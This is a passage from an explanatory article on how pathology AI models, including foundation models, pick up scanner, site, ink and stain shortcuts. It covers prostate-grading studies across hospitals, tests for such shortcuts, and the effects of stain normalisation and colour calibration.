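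Some models do not follow this trend. Hibou-L was trained on more than a million slides and had the worst median CRoMa on Camelyon. CONCH was trained on about 21,000 slides and a large set of captioned images, and tied for the best. Captions rarely mention the scanner, so training on them may make a model rely more on tissue features, but CONCH also differs from Hibou-L in other ways.

Scores can also depend on which slides a model was trained on. Midnight-12k, which was trained only on TCGA, ranked seventh on Camelyon but first on the TCGA dataset. Grisi and colleagues think the overlap may have helped. It can't be the whole explanation, because Midnight-12k also ranked first on the oesophagus dataset, and other models trained on TCGA had no such advantage.

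### Prostate grading at another hospital

The most striking failure was in prostate cancer grading, a task close to clinical practice. *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (Gustafsson and Rantalainen, 2024; revised 2026) tested eleven foundation models on PANDA, a public collection of 10,616 prostate biopsy slides from Radboud in the Netherlands and Karolinska in Sweden. The two sites used different scanners and laboratory procedures. The researchers left the foundation models unchanged and trained downstream models to predict the cancer grade.

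A downstream model using UNI reached a kappa of 0.888 when the training and test data both included slides from Radboud and Karolinska. Training it only on Radboud slides and testing it on Karolinska slides lowered kappa to 0.247. The drop was large for all eleven foundation models.

The sites also differ in how common each grade is, but this explains little of the drop in performance. The drop was only slightly smaller when the researchers used equal numbers of slides from every grade. Changing the mix of grades within Radboud lowered performance much less than switching sites did.

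Some of the drop may have other causes. PANDA doesn't identify patients, so the researchers could not split the slides by patient, which may have inflated the 0.888. Pathologists at the two hospitals may also have graded differently. Neither seems likely to explain most of such a large drop.

Adding more training slides from Radboud improved results at Radboud but not at Karolinska. Replacing even a small share of them with Karolinska slides raised performance at Karolinska almost to the level of a model trained only on Karolinska slides. The foundation model's embeddings therefore contained the information needed to grade Karolinska slides, but the downstream model had not learned to use it from Radboud slides alone.

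A high robustness score did not guarantee success in this test. CONCH was among the weakest models in several cross-site tests, despite its high CRoMa on Camelyon. H0-mini, a small model designed to be robust, did not clearly outperform H-optimus-0, the much larger model it learned from. Both indices measure how embeddings are arranged for particular tissues and centres, but grading performance at a new hospital also depends on the downstream model and its training data.

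Foundation models can lose accuracy on new slides even within a single hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* tested seven of them on classifying tiles by growth pattern, the basis of prostate grading, using nine Radboud slides from nine patients. The models were 72% to 80% accurate when the training and test tiles came from the same slide, but only 47% to 60% accurate on a slide they had not trained on. HistoEncoder, which was pretrained on prostate tissue, did best on new slides even though its embeddings were also the best for identifying which slide a tile came from. The ranking is uncertain with only nine slides, but this is another case of a model generalising comparatively well despite encoding a trace of the source slide.

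Training the downstream model on diverse data can make a large difference. *A Panacea for Artificial Intelligence in Pathology?* (Mulliqi et al., 2025) compared foundation models with GleasonAI, a network trained end to end for prostate grading, on more than 100,000 biopsy cores from 15 sites. GleasonAI matched the foundation models and sometimes did better.

*Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (Ji, Zelic et al., 2026) tested GleasonAI on 10,366 archived cores from 14 Swedish regions. It compared GleasonAI with two foundation models, UNI and Virchow2, using downstream models trained on the same data as GleasonAI. The foundation models remained competitive across regions. In the larger of the study's two patient groups, GleasonAI agreed best with the pathologist on Gleason score (the traditional prostate cancer grade) in 7 of the 14 regions, and at least one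 foundation model did as well or better in the other 7.

Slide age made more difference. GleasonAI's kappa was 0.83 for cores from 1998 to 2001 and 0.87 for those from 2012 to 2015. Agreement with the pathologist fell more clearly for UNI and Virchow2 as the slides got older. The researchers scanned all the slides on the same type of scanner and balanced the grades across periods, so fading or older preparation methods are more plausible causes than the scanner. The comparison was exploratory, and some of the researchers helped develop GleasonAI, so an independent team should repeat it before anyone concludes that foundation models are worse at reading old slides.

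## How can a team find out whether a model relies on an artefact?

Teams need tests aimed at particular artefacts, because a model's accuracy at a new hospital can drop for other reasons, or stay high because a shortcut also works there. The table lists six such tests, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Count diagnoses by scanner, site and date | A shortcut may be available | Whether a model can see it in the image |
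| Predict the diagnosis from metadata or background alone | How accurate a shortcut could be | Whether the real model uses it |
| Train a linear probe | The embedding encodes the trace | Whether the diagnosis depends on it |
| Report results separately for each scanner, site or type of mark | Accuracy depends on the mix of groups | Whether the trace or something that accompanies it is the cause |
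| Draw a heatmap | A certain place influenced the prediction | Which property of that place mattered |
| Change only the artefact | The prediction depends on the artefact | How often this causes errors in practice |

### Counting diagnoses by scanner and site

A team can do a simple count before training, because it needs no model. Some correlations are harmless, and it takes medical knowledge to tell which. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* gives the example of a patient's age, which may well correlate with the diagnosis but should not correlate with the choice of scanner.

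The protocol for an AI system that grades prostate biopsies, *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, is a useful example. For each group of patients, it lists the scanner's make and model, usually its serial number, and where and when the slides were scanned. The following table combines this list with the protocol's counts of cancer grades for three validation sets. Grades run from 1 to 5, with 5 the most aggressive.

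| Slides from | Scanner | Slides | Benign | Grade 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stavanger, Norway | Hamamatsu | 1,156 | 64% | 10% |
| Synlab, Switzerland | Philips | 2,434 | 65% | 6% |
| Synlab, France | Philips | 515 | 72% | 3% |

The comparison is rough because the Swiss and French laboratories did not grade every slide separately. But in a training set of slides like these, the look of a Hamamatsu scan would be weak evidence of a high grade.

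To prevent this, the researchers planned to sample the training slides so that grade no longer correlated with laboratory or scanner. The protocol does not give a formula, but a common method is to draw each slide with a weight of

w = P(grade) / P(grade | scanner)

If 5% of all training slides are high-grade, but 10% of one scanner's slides are, that scanner's high-grade slides get a weight of 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. Weighting every slide this way equalises the mix of grades across scanners, unless a scanner has no slides of some grade.

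The researchers handled pen marks differently, by masking the background on every slide. In the Stockholm and Stavanger collections, they also washed and rescanned slides if ink lay on the tissue or had disturbed the focus. They excluded slides when neither measure was possible.

They also excluded Stockholm slides on which the ink and the diagnosis disagreed, such as a benign slide with a cancer outline. This probably removed recording errors, but it also meant that ink perfectly predicted cancer among the remaining slides as first scanned. A model could therefore use any ink or ink-related blur left after masking and washing as an unusually reliable shortcut.

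Some confounders remained. All the Stavanger slides went through one Hamamatsu scanner, and all the Radboud slides through one model of 3DHISTECH scanner, so the scanner's effect can't be separated from the laboratory's in those collections. Different pathologists also graded different collections, and a model may seem to fail at a new hospital because the pathologists there grade more strictly. To check for differences in grading, one experienced pathologist regraded between 41 and 72 slides from each of nine collections. According to the protocol, these differences cannot be fully eliminated, and most of the patients were white.

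The protocol guards against inflated results mainly by testing the system on images from laboratories and scanners that were not used to develop it. A good result would be reassuring, but a poor one could be due to the laboratory, the scanner, the patients or the pathologists, since all of them change together.

### What can a model predict without seeing the tissue?

Once a count has shown a correlation, a team can measure how well it predicts the label by training a simple baseline model on only the scanner, site and year. If this baseline reaches an AUC of 0.75, an AUC of 0.80 from a deep network on the same slides does not show that the network learned much from the tissue.

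A variant uses the images but hides the relevant part. *Open-source framework for detecting bias and overfitting for large pathology images* (Sildnes, Shvetsov and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from chest X-rays, in which a COVID-19 model did equally well after researchers had removed most of the lungs from the images. In pathology, the equivalent test trains a model on tiles of bare glass. If that model can detect cancer, the information must come from the workflow. If it can't, a model trained on tissue may still rely on a stain shortcut, because bare glass holds little or no stain.

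Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, turned this idea into a tool called G-AUDIT, developed at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA. It gives each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of an image, two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis Y, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty left once the attribute A is known. In the earlier example with ink on 60% of cancer slides and 5% of benign ones, knowing whether a slide has ink lowers the uncertainty from 0.693 to 0.498, so the utility of ink is 0.195. G-AUDIT also adjusts for chance, so its values are on a different scale.

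Detectability measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. The measure could be misleading if the network guessed the attribute by recognising the disease. For instance, if most images from one year showed melanoma, recognising melanoma would help the network guess the year. The tool can avoid this problem by training a separate network for each diagnosis.

The researchers applied G-AUDIT to a public collection of 25,331 skin images. The year had a utility of 0.052 and a detectability of 0.862, and each image's original height and width scored about the same. Age had a utility of 0.035 but a detectability of only 0.112. Although the researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions, the network could still predict an image's original size, probably because the size indicates the camera or clinic.

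To test how much harm a link with a utility of only 0.05 could do, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images, varied how closely it matched the diagnosis in training, and reversed the link in the test images. When the link was as strong as that of year or image size, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, since few hospitals would have a completely reversed correlation. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which describes the tool's forerunner, reports that in tests with similar marks and hundreds of trained models, the method reliably found marks that were almost invisible.

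Drenkow and colleagues tested G-AUDIT on skin images, health records and intensive-care data, but not on pathology slides. The tool should work on slides in principle, but only for attributes recorded in the data. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, an August 2026 report on G-AUDIT, describes a skin collection where rulers were common in images from a cancer clinic. G-AUDIT might flag the clinic, but it could not score the rulers unless the data listed which images contained one. It would also need a record of which slides have pen marks, and few slide collections include one.

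### What a linear probe can and cannot show

Once a team has a model, it can check whether the embeddings encode a trace. Free software from Sildnes and colleagues works with any model that produces embeddings. It trains linear probes and draws UMAP plots, two-dimensional maps that place similar embeddings close together. A probe took about 30 seconds on an ordinary PC with a good graphics card, so developers can repeat the test during training to see whether a site signature is emerging.

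To demonstrate it, the researchers used squamous lung cancer slides from the five TCGA institutions with the most tiles. They balanced the tiles by institution and tumour stage, so that a probe could not do well just by recognising advanced cancer. Guessing the institution at random would be right 20% of the time. They compared the foundation model Phikon-v2 with a smaller network, Inception-V4, that they had trained on the same TCGA collection.

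| Share of tiles used to train the probe | Phikon-v2 | Inception-V4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 61.1% | 35.6% |
| 25% | 53.4% | 31.0% |
| 5% | 42.9% | 29.3% |

Both networks encode the institution, Phikon-v2 much more strongly. But the score depends heavily on how many tiles the probe learns from. It also depends on the choice of slides and centres, since de Jong and colleagues got 99.3% for the same foundation model in a different set-up. Probe scores are therefore only useful for comparing models tested in the same way. A low score may simply mean that the probe had too few examples, particularly for marks that occur on only a few slides.

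The plots also need careful interpretation. Phikon-v2's embeddings visibly separated by institution, but the standard measures of clustering were close to zero for both networks. Each institution's tiles formed several small clusters instead of one large one, which scores poorly on these measures.

Sildnes and colleagues take the visible separation as a sign that Phikon-v2 uses site artefacts, but they did not test any diagnosis. They acknowledge that a probe can succeed even if the model is not biased.

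A small example shows why. Suppose an embedding contains just two numbers, t for the tissue and s for the site, where s is +1 at hospital A and −1 at hospital B. A probe can read s and name the hospital every time. Two downstream models might then compute

model 1: log-odds of cancer = 2t
model 2: log-odds of cancer = 2t + 1.5s

Model 1's output doesn't depend on the hospital. For the same tissue, Model 2's log-odds are 3 points higher at hospital A than at hospital B, enough to raise a probability from 0.18 to 0.82. The probe's result is the same for both models because it depends only on the embedding, and the robustness index has the same limitation.

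Requiring several tests of the embeddings to agree reduces false alarms but can miss weak shortcuts. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which describes a toolkit tested mainly on chest X-rays, compared 12 detection methods on artificial data. When the data contained no shortcut, three methods still raised alarms, but a rule requiring at least seven to agree raised none. Only five methods detected a weak shortcut, so the same rule would have missed it.

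### Do the results hold within each group?

The next test is to check the model's predictions within a single group of patients. If the model relies on differences between groups, it should do worse there. For example, a hypothetical model might recognise only a tumour's grade and give every high-grade tumour the same high score for a mutation. Among high-grade tumours alone, it could not distinguish those with the mutation from those without it.

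| Patients | With mutation | Without mutation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| High grade | 70 | 30 | 0.50 |
| Low grade | 10 | 90 | 0.50 |
| All | 80 | 120 | 0.81 |

The overall AUC of 0.81 looks respectable, but within each grade the model can't tell who has the mutation.

Dawood and colleagues at the University of Warwick and elsewhere found a milder version of this in their study of 8,221 patients with breast, bowel, lung or endometrial cancer. In the study's *Peer Review File*, published by Nature Biomedical Engineering, they report results for predicting *TP53* mutations in endometrial cancer with features from the foundation model TITAN. A simple classifier had an AUC of 0.83 across all TCGA patients and 0.77 among those with high-grade tumours. On patients from another collection, CPTAC, its AUCs were 0.61 and 0.53. A different model's AUC fell from 0.70 among high-grade TCGA tumours to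 0.36 among high-grade CPTAC tumours, which is worse than guessing. The researchers attribute this to a weaker link between grade and mutation in CPTAC.

Among white breast-cancer patients alone, the AUC for predicting oestrogen receptor status was 0.85 overall but 0.66 for grade 1 tumours. Differences in ancestry between patients are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

These shortcuts are biological correlations, not traces of the workflow. A high grade is a real property of the tumour that a pathologist would also see, but the model wrongly treats it as if it were the mutation. This can affect treatment. University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* gives the example of *BRAF* mutations, which often accompany microsatellite instability in bowel cancer. The two call for different drugs, so a model that confuses them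 could lead doctors to choose the wrong one.

The university also reports that the AI models were just over 80% accurate on some tasks, compared with about 75% for predictions from the pathologist's grade alone. The grade-only predictions are the same kind of baseline as a model given only the scanner and site. The small difference suggests that the images added little accuracy.

Stratifying works the same way for workflow traces. If "high grade" and "low grade" in the invented table were "scanner A" and "scanner B", a model that recognised only the scanner would also have an AUC of 0.81 overall and 0.50 on each scanner. A team can also stratify slides by whether they have ink, or by whether they were made before or after a change of stain. Preserved-site cross-validation is a related test, but it changes which sites the model learns from, whereas stratifying only regroups the results of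 a finished model.

AUC can be lower within groups even when the model uses no shortcut, because patients within a group may be harder to tell apart, especially if the group contains few obvious cases. Small groups also give erratic results. Dawood and colleagues recommend permutation tests alongside stratified results, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026). One such test shuffles the group labels many times and checks whether random groups of the same size show an equally large drop.

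A constant shift in one scanner's scores doesn't change the AUC within that scanner's slides, so the team should also compare each scanner's sensitivity and specificity at the model's usual threshold. If the model wrongly flags a much larger share of benign slides from scanner A than from scanner B, scanner A may be raising the scores, or the benign tissue scanned on it may look more like cancer.

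### Why a heatmap can show ink but not a colour cast

A heatmap colours a slide according to how much each area seems to have influenced the prediction. Some heatmaps show the model's attention weights, and others show how the score changes when software covers an area or alters its pixels. Unlike a table of results, a heatmap can link a single prediction to a specific place on the slide, so it is good at finding local marks. If the brightest area is a pen stroke next to the tumour, the team has good reason to suspect that the model relies on the ink.

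A map made by removing tiles and measuring the change in the model's output can reveal ink on part of a slide, but not a colour cast that affects every tile equally. Suppose a slide has 100 equally weighted tiles whose contributions are averaged, and an artefact raises the slide's log-odds of cancer by 1.2. If the artefact is ink on ten tiles, each of those tiles contributes 12 and the rest contribute nothing. Removing the inked tiles lowers the average from 1.2 to 0, so the map highlights them. If the artefact is a colour cast, every tile contributes 1.2. Removing any ten leaves the average at 1.2, so the map shows no effect from the colour.

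The map would still highlight something, usually the tumour, because the tissue evidence differs from tile to tile. A pathologist who sees this may conclude that the model uses the right features. But the shape of the nuclei and their shade of blue occupy the same pixels, so the map can't show which one the model responded to. Compression and slight blur across the whole slide are just as hard to detect from the map.

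Heatmaps can mislead about local marks too. A tile can receive high attention without causing errors, as the study of brain and spinal cord tissue found for blood. People also tend to look at a few striking examples. It is better to pick slides at random and compare the share of the highlighted area that is ink with the share of the whole slide that is ink.

### Changing only the artefact

The most convincing test is to change the artefact, leave the tissue alone and run the same model again. To test for scanner effects, a team can scan the same glass slides on another device. The prostate researchers had 287 slides scanned on five scanners and another 503 on two, and planned to report how often the system's answer changed. To test for stain colour, a team can recolour a whole slide with software, which also tests for the colour cast that a heatmap does not show.

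To test whether a model relies on ink, a team can compare its results on scans of the same slides made before and after cleaning the glass. The prostate researchers may already have such pairs, since they washed and rescanned some of their slides. But the protocol calls for keeping only the latest scan from each scanner and does not include a comparison.

This experiment needs two controls. The team should rescan some slides without cleaning them, because scores can change between two scans of the same slide for reasons unrelated to ink, such as a different focus. It should also add ink to benign slides, because cleaning marked cancers can show only whether the model misses them without ink, not whether ink causes false alarms.

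Synthetic ink takes less work because software can add it to thousands of slides. The graded stress test of the prostate-cancer model added other artefacts this way. The pasted mark may also change the model's output by covering useful tissue, so the team should paste a patch of ordinary tissue or bare glass of the same shape in the same place and compare the results. Nauta and colleagues used a similar control in their skin study.

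If adding ink to a slide changes a model's score, that does not prove the model learned a shortcut, because an unfamiliar object can disturb any model. The direction of the change is a clue. If ink was more common on cancer slides in training, a model that learned the shortcut should give a higher cancer score when ink is added, whether the slide is benign or malignant. Disturbance from an unfamiliar object could also raise the score on both kinds of slide, but only by chance.

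Retraining the model gives a firmer answer. *Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology*, a paper on predicting protein interactions, describes changing the training data or the model to remove a suspected bias, then comparing performance before and after. To test for reliance on ink, the team would train a second model on slides where ink is equally common with every diagnosis, then run both models on the same test slides with and without added ink. If the ink raises cancer scores much more in the original model, the likely reason is the association between ink and cancer in its training data. Training each model several times would show whether the difference is larger than the usual variation between runs.

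## Does standardising colour before the model sees the image help?

If tests show that colour affects a model's answers, one remedy is to standardise the images' colours before the model analyses them. At one hospital, correcting the scanner's colours raised the share of cancers that a model found from 52% to 90%. But colour correction has made some models worse, and it leaves most other traces of slide preparation and scanning in the image.

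### Stain normalisation

Many laboratories standardise colour with the method in *A Method for Normalizing Histology Slides for Quantitative Analysis* (Macenko, Niethammer and colleagues, 2009). It treats an H&E image as a mixture of two dyes, estimates how much of each dye every pixel contains, and rebuilds the image with the dye colours of a reference slide.

Pixel values record how much light gets through the tissue, and the effects of two dyes on that light multiply. If one dye lets through a half and the other a fifth, together they let through a tenth. A logarithm turns the multiplication into addition. For each pixel's red, green and blue values, the software computes

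OD = −log₁₀(I/255)

where I is the value from 0 to 255 and OD is the optical density. Clear glass has an OD of 0. As Ruifrok (2001), in *Quantification of histochemical staining*, explains, the amount of dye determines the optical density by the Lambert-Beer law, so twice as much dye gives twice the density.

Take a purple pixel with the values 101, 61 and 162:

- Red: −log₁₀(101/255) = 0.402
- Green: −log₁₀(61/255) = 0.621
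- Blue: −log₁₀(162/255) = 0.197

Each dye absorbs red, green and blue in a fixed ratio, called its stain direction. A pixel that contains both dyes must lie somewhere between the two directions, so the software looks for the edges of the cloud of pixels:

1. Discard nearly clear pixels, with an OD below 0.15.
2. Fit a plane through the remaining pixels and project them onto it.
3. Measure each pixel's angle within the plane.
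4. Take the 1st and 99th percentiles of the angles as the two stain directions. Using percentiles instead of the extremes reduces the influence of noise.

Suppose the directions are (0.65, 0.70, 0.29) for haematoxylin and (0.07, 0.99, 0.11) for eosin. The pixel then contains about 0.6 units of haematoxylin and 0.2 of eosin. For red, these amounts give 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.07 = 0.404, close to the measured 0.402, and green and blue fit equally well.

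The software then scales the amount of each dye so that its 99th percentile matches that of the reference slide. If the 99th percentile for haematoxylin is 1.2 on this slide and 1.0 on the reference, the pixel's haematoxylin falls from 0.6 to 0.5. If the values for eosin are 0.8 and 1.0, the pixel's eosin rises from 0.2 to 0.25. With reference colour directions of (0.55, 0.78, 0.30) for haematoxylin and (0.10, 0.95, 0.29) for eosin, the rebuilt pixel has red, green and blue values of 128, 60 and 153, which make it slightly lighter and redder than before.

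The scaling assumes that the darkest nuclei on every slide should be equally dark. If a tumour's nuclei really are darker than those on the reference slide, the software will make them too pale. The software also finds two stain directions in every tile, even a tile of muscle that contains hardly any haematoxylin.

Simpler methods match the overall colours of an image to the reference. Reinhard's method matches the average and spread of each colour channel, and histogram matching matches the whole distribution. Because both use colours from the whole tile, one dark fold can change the colour of undamaged tissue elsewhere in it. Jabar, Torkpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Color Normalization Methods in Histopathology*, normalised tiles with a fold or blurred patch left in, and again with that area painted white. Nuclei in the undamaged tissue looked different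 between the two versions, especially with these two methods. The white paint also changes a tile's average colour, so the test does not isolate the effect of the artefact. Jabar and colleagues sensibly recommend removing artefacts before normalising.

Comparisons of these methods can contradict each other. Vahadane's method separates the dyes with a different algorithm from Macenko's. When Khan and colleagues applied it to their sections from 66 laboratories, it turned the blank background pink in most cases and lost the blue-purple of haematoxylin completely. In Jabar and colleagues' tests, it left the background almost unchanged. Khan's team recoloured whole slides, while Jabar's team recoloured small tiles, so how a team applies a method may matter as much as which method it chooses.

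Khan and colleagues got the closest match to the reference with histogram matching. But their sections came from the same blocks, so the colour distributions should have been similar. Histogram matching is riskier when one slide is mostly tumour and the other mostly fat.

### Repainting with generative networks

Neural networks can also learn to recolour images. A common choice is CycleGAN, which needs no matching pairs of images. A generator repaints tiles from one laboratory, while a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell the results from real tiles from the target laboratory. Training rewards the generator for fooling the discriminator. To keep the tissue recognisable, another generator converts each tile back, and training penalises the difference

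|F(G(a)) − a|

where a is the original tile, G repaints it and F reverses the change.

This penalty does not guarantee that G preserves the tissue. If 80% of the target laboratory's tiles show tumour but only 20% of the source tiles do, changing only the colour leaves too few tumour tiles to match the target. G can fool the discriminator more often by making some healthy tiles look like tumour, as long as F can turn them back.

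In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained CycleGANs to convert simulated brain scans from one type of MRI image into another. In every run, half of the source images showed a tumour, while the share among the target images varied from none to all. As that share rose, a separate classifier detected tumours in more of the converted test images. When all the target images were healthy, the network removed tumours. The direction of the effect was clear, although the classifier was only 80% accurate and the extreme cases were deliberate.

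Researchers have seen similar changes in pathology but have not measured how often they alter a diagnosis. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of stain variation and color normalization for prognostic predictions in pathology*, found that CycleGAN made nuclei in lung cancers look darker and more irregular, which could make a tumour appear more aggressive. Khan and colleagues saw CycleGAN create false detail in the empty spaces of fat tissue. Jabar and colleagues found that three other generative methods visibly coloured 56% to 99% of the blank background and added texture to it.

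Cohen and colleagues advise doctors not to diagnose from converted images, because the conversion can add or remove signs of disease. A model that diagnoses from these images faces the same risk. Training the generator, the network that converts the images, on a similar mix of tissue from both laboratories should reduce that risk.

### Random colours during training

Augmentation leaves the images in use alone. During training, as *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* describes, software commonly separates the two dyes and randomly changes the amount of each,

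s′ = αs + β

where s is the amount of a dye in a pixel, and α and β are random numbers drawn afresh for each tile. With β at 0 and α between 0.8 and 1.2, the 0.6 units of haematoxylin in the purple pixel become anything from 0.48 to 0.72. The label stays the same, so colour becomes a less reliable clue.

The range of scaling factors has to be wide enough to make colours from different hospitals overlap. Suppose the average amount of haematoxylin is 1.0 at hospital A and 1.6 at hospital B. Multiplying these averages by factors from 0.8 to 1.2 gives 0.8 to 1.2 for A and 1.28 to 1.92 for B. These ranges don't overlap, so a model can still tell the hospitals apart by colour. Factors from 0.6 to 1.4 would make them overlap, but would also hide real differences in how dark the nuclei are.

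*Stain Consistency Learning* compared ten ways of handling stain variation in models that outline tissue structures, using H&E and another stain. Traditional normalisation helped little, while augmentation improved performance significantly. This agrees with the earlier tumour-classifier experiment, in which randomising colours removed most of the performance loss on other scanners. Ji and colleagues caution that augmentation designed for one dataset may not cover the variation in another.

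### Calibrating the scanner with a slide of known colours

Colour calibration corrects the scanner rather than matching one tissue image to another. *Color Management in Digital Pathology* (Revie, Shires and colleagues, 2014) describes early work on calibration test materials by members of the International Color Consortium, which sets standards for colour profiles.

The slide that Ji and colleagues used, called Sierra, carries patches of a plastic-like biopolymer that takes up dyes much as tissue does. Some patches hold haematoxylin and eosin in different strengths, and others hold other common stains. The process has three steps:

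1. The manufacturer measures the true colour of each patch with a spectrophotometer, an instrument that records how much light passes through at each wavelength.
2. The laboratory scans the slide with its usual settings. Software compares the recorded colours with the true ones and builds a colour profile for that scanner, estimating the colours between the patches.
3. Software uses the profile to convert every patient image from that scanner to a standard colour space.

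The laboratory needs no reference tissue or training images, and the correction cannot invent cells because it only converts colours. But the calibration slide lasts for 100 uses or 12 months, according to Ji and colleagues.

### The effect on prostate cancer diagnosis

Ji and colleagues published their test as a preprint in 2023 and in *Modern Pathology* in 2025. They trained a prostate-cancer system on 3,651 slides from the Stockholm study, using labels derived from pen marks. They tested it on 1,161 slides from three hospitals: 229 from Karolinska in Stockholm, 72 from Aarhus in Denmark and 860 from Stavanger in Norway. The training slides and each hospital's test slides came from different laboratories and scanner models. They used the same Sierra slide for three of the scanners and a new one for the scanner in Stavanger.

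The researchers trained separate versions of the system on uncorrected images, calibrated images, and images recoloured by Macenko's method or CycleGAN, and processed each version's test images in the same way as its training images. They used 100 other slides from Karolinska to choose the threshold for detecting cancer, then applied that threshold at all three hospitals. Kappa measures agreement with pathologists on the cancer grade.

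| Hospital | Measure | Uncorrected | Calibration slide | Macenko | CycleGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karolinska | Sensitivity | 98.7% | 95.5% | 98.1% | 96.1% |
| | Specificity | 81.3% | 98.7% | 88.0% | 96.0% |
| | AUC | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| | Kappa | 0.354 | 0.738 | 0.650 | 0.655 |
| Aarhus | Sensitivity | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| | Specificity | 96.7% | 93.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
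| | AUC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| | Kappa | 0.423 | 0.452 | 0.408 | 0.368 |
| Stavanger | Sensitivity | 51.8% | 90.4% | 37.8% | 96.8% |
| | Specificity | 99.7% | 95.9% | 95.4% | 88.2% |
| | AUC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| | Kappa | 0.439 | 0.619 | 0.281 | 0.623 |

Calibration improved detection most at Stavanger, where missed cancers fell from 121 to 24 out of 251, but false alarms rose from 2 to 25 among 609 benign slides. At Karolinska, false alarms fell from 14 to 1, but missed cancers rose from 2 to 7.

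Colour calibration hardly changed the AUC, so the uncorrected system already ranked the slides well. It did make the predicted probabilities better calibrated, so a fixed threshold worked better. Because the AUC was 0.98, choosing a new threshold for Stavanger would probably also have recovered much of the lost sensitivity, but Ji and colleagues did not test this. Unlike using the calibration slide, choosing a new threshold would require diagnosed slides from each new hospital.

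The two software methods were less consistent. Macenko's method helped at Karolinska but made the system perform much worse at Stavanger, where even the ranking suffered. CycleGAN worked as well as calibration at Stavanger, where it had 368 slides to train on, but did poorly at Aarhus, where it had 30. The researchers suspect that it had too few training slides there.

The Aarhus results are uncertain because there were few slides, and only six had a grade of 3 or higher. Local pathologists graded the slides at Aarhus and Stavanger, so different grading habits may explain some of the disagreement. On at least two of the scanners, more than a year passed between scanning the tissue and scanning the calibration slide, so the profiles may have been less accurate than in routine use.

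Richard Salmon, one of the authors, had a commercial interest in the result. At the time of the preprint he worked for FFEI, which made the slide, and by 2025 he was founder and chief executive of PathQA, which now makes it. These companies also computed the colour profiles, so an independent team should repeat the experiment. The protocol for the prostate AI system, *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, includes another test of colour calibration.

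### Does it still help with foundation models?

Ji and colleagues added a second system, built on the foundation model UNI, to the published version of their study. Without calibration, its kappa at Karolinska was 0.739, the same as the older system's with calibration. Calibration raised the new system's kappa to 0.760 at Karolinska, from 0.424 to 0.459 at Aarhus, and from 0.547 to 0.670 at Stavanger. Only the Stavanger gain was statistically significant. Specificity there rose from 67% to 85%, but sensitivity fell from 97% to 91%. Calibration can therefore still be useful with a foundation model, though the gain may be small.

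The evidence for stain normalisation is weaker. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) tested UNI, Prov-GigaPath and Virchow on three outside datasets and found that normalisation helped only in some cases. On one dataset, it changed the accuracy of UNI and Prov-GigaPath by 12 to 13 percentage points in opposite directions.

Normalisation can also remove useful information. *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025) found that Macenko's method made every model's embeddings less specific to the individual slide, as intended. It also made them less specific to the disease, though to a lesser degree.

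Khan and colleagues ran UNI-2 on their colon sections before and after colour normalisation. All eight methods shifted the embeddings substantially. Macenko's method and CycleGAN brought the embeddings of different sections closer together, which is desirable because the tissue was nearly the same, while another generative method and Vahadane's method spread them further apart. Closer embeddings do not necessarily lead to better diagnoses, and the researchers did not test diagnosis.

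One reason for the mixed results may be that normalised images differ from those a foundation model learned from. Using unnormalised images can also reduce performance if the model learned mostly from normalised ones. In *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (2025), models that combine images and text did 2% to 12% worse on tiles without Macenko normalisation than on normalised tiles from the same slides. The paper's explanation is that much of their training data was normalised. A team should therefore start with the colour processing used in pretraining and change it only if tests on local slides show a benefit.

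*SemaNorm* (2026) trains recolouring software to limit the side effects by preserving both cell structure and a foundation model's embeddings. The software shifted the embeddings less than conventional methods did and improved results for models that are sensitive to stain. The comparison did not include other neural-network methods.

### What colour correction leaves in the image

Lin and colleagues show that colour correction may achieve little even within one laboratory. They used tumour blocks from 154 lung-cancer patients to predict whether the cancer would spread. The laboratory cut and stained a second set of sections from the same blocks about eight months after the first. The two sets were only 10 to 20 microns apart, and the laboratory scanned both on the same type of scanner. The table shows the AUC for patients the model had not trained on.

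| Training batch | Test batch | Original colours | Vahadane | CycleGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| First | Second | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Second | Second | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Second | First | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The model did little better than guessing between batches, and neither recolouring method changed that significantly. Macenko's and Reinhard's methods did not help either, and a model based on Prov-GigaPath failed in the same way.

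Lin and colleagues suspect that the model did poorly between batches because of subtle staining differences that the software could not correct. This is possible, since a pathologist could still tell the batches apart after normalisation. But the sections may also have differed in thickness. The prediction may have been unreliable from the start, since pathologists can do little better than guess on this task and each test set had only 36 patients. A model that relied on a shortcut present only within each batch would also do well within a batch and poorly between batches.

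Colour correction cannot remove some differences between images. Changing a pixel's colour does not restore detail lost through poor focus, low resolution or compression. A thick section contains more overlapping nuclei, which still overlap after software makes them paler. This helps to explain why Howard and colleagues could still identify hospitals after normalisation.

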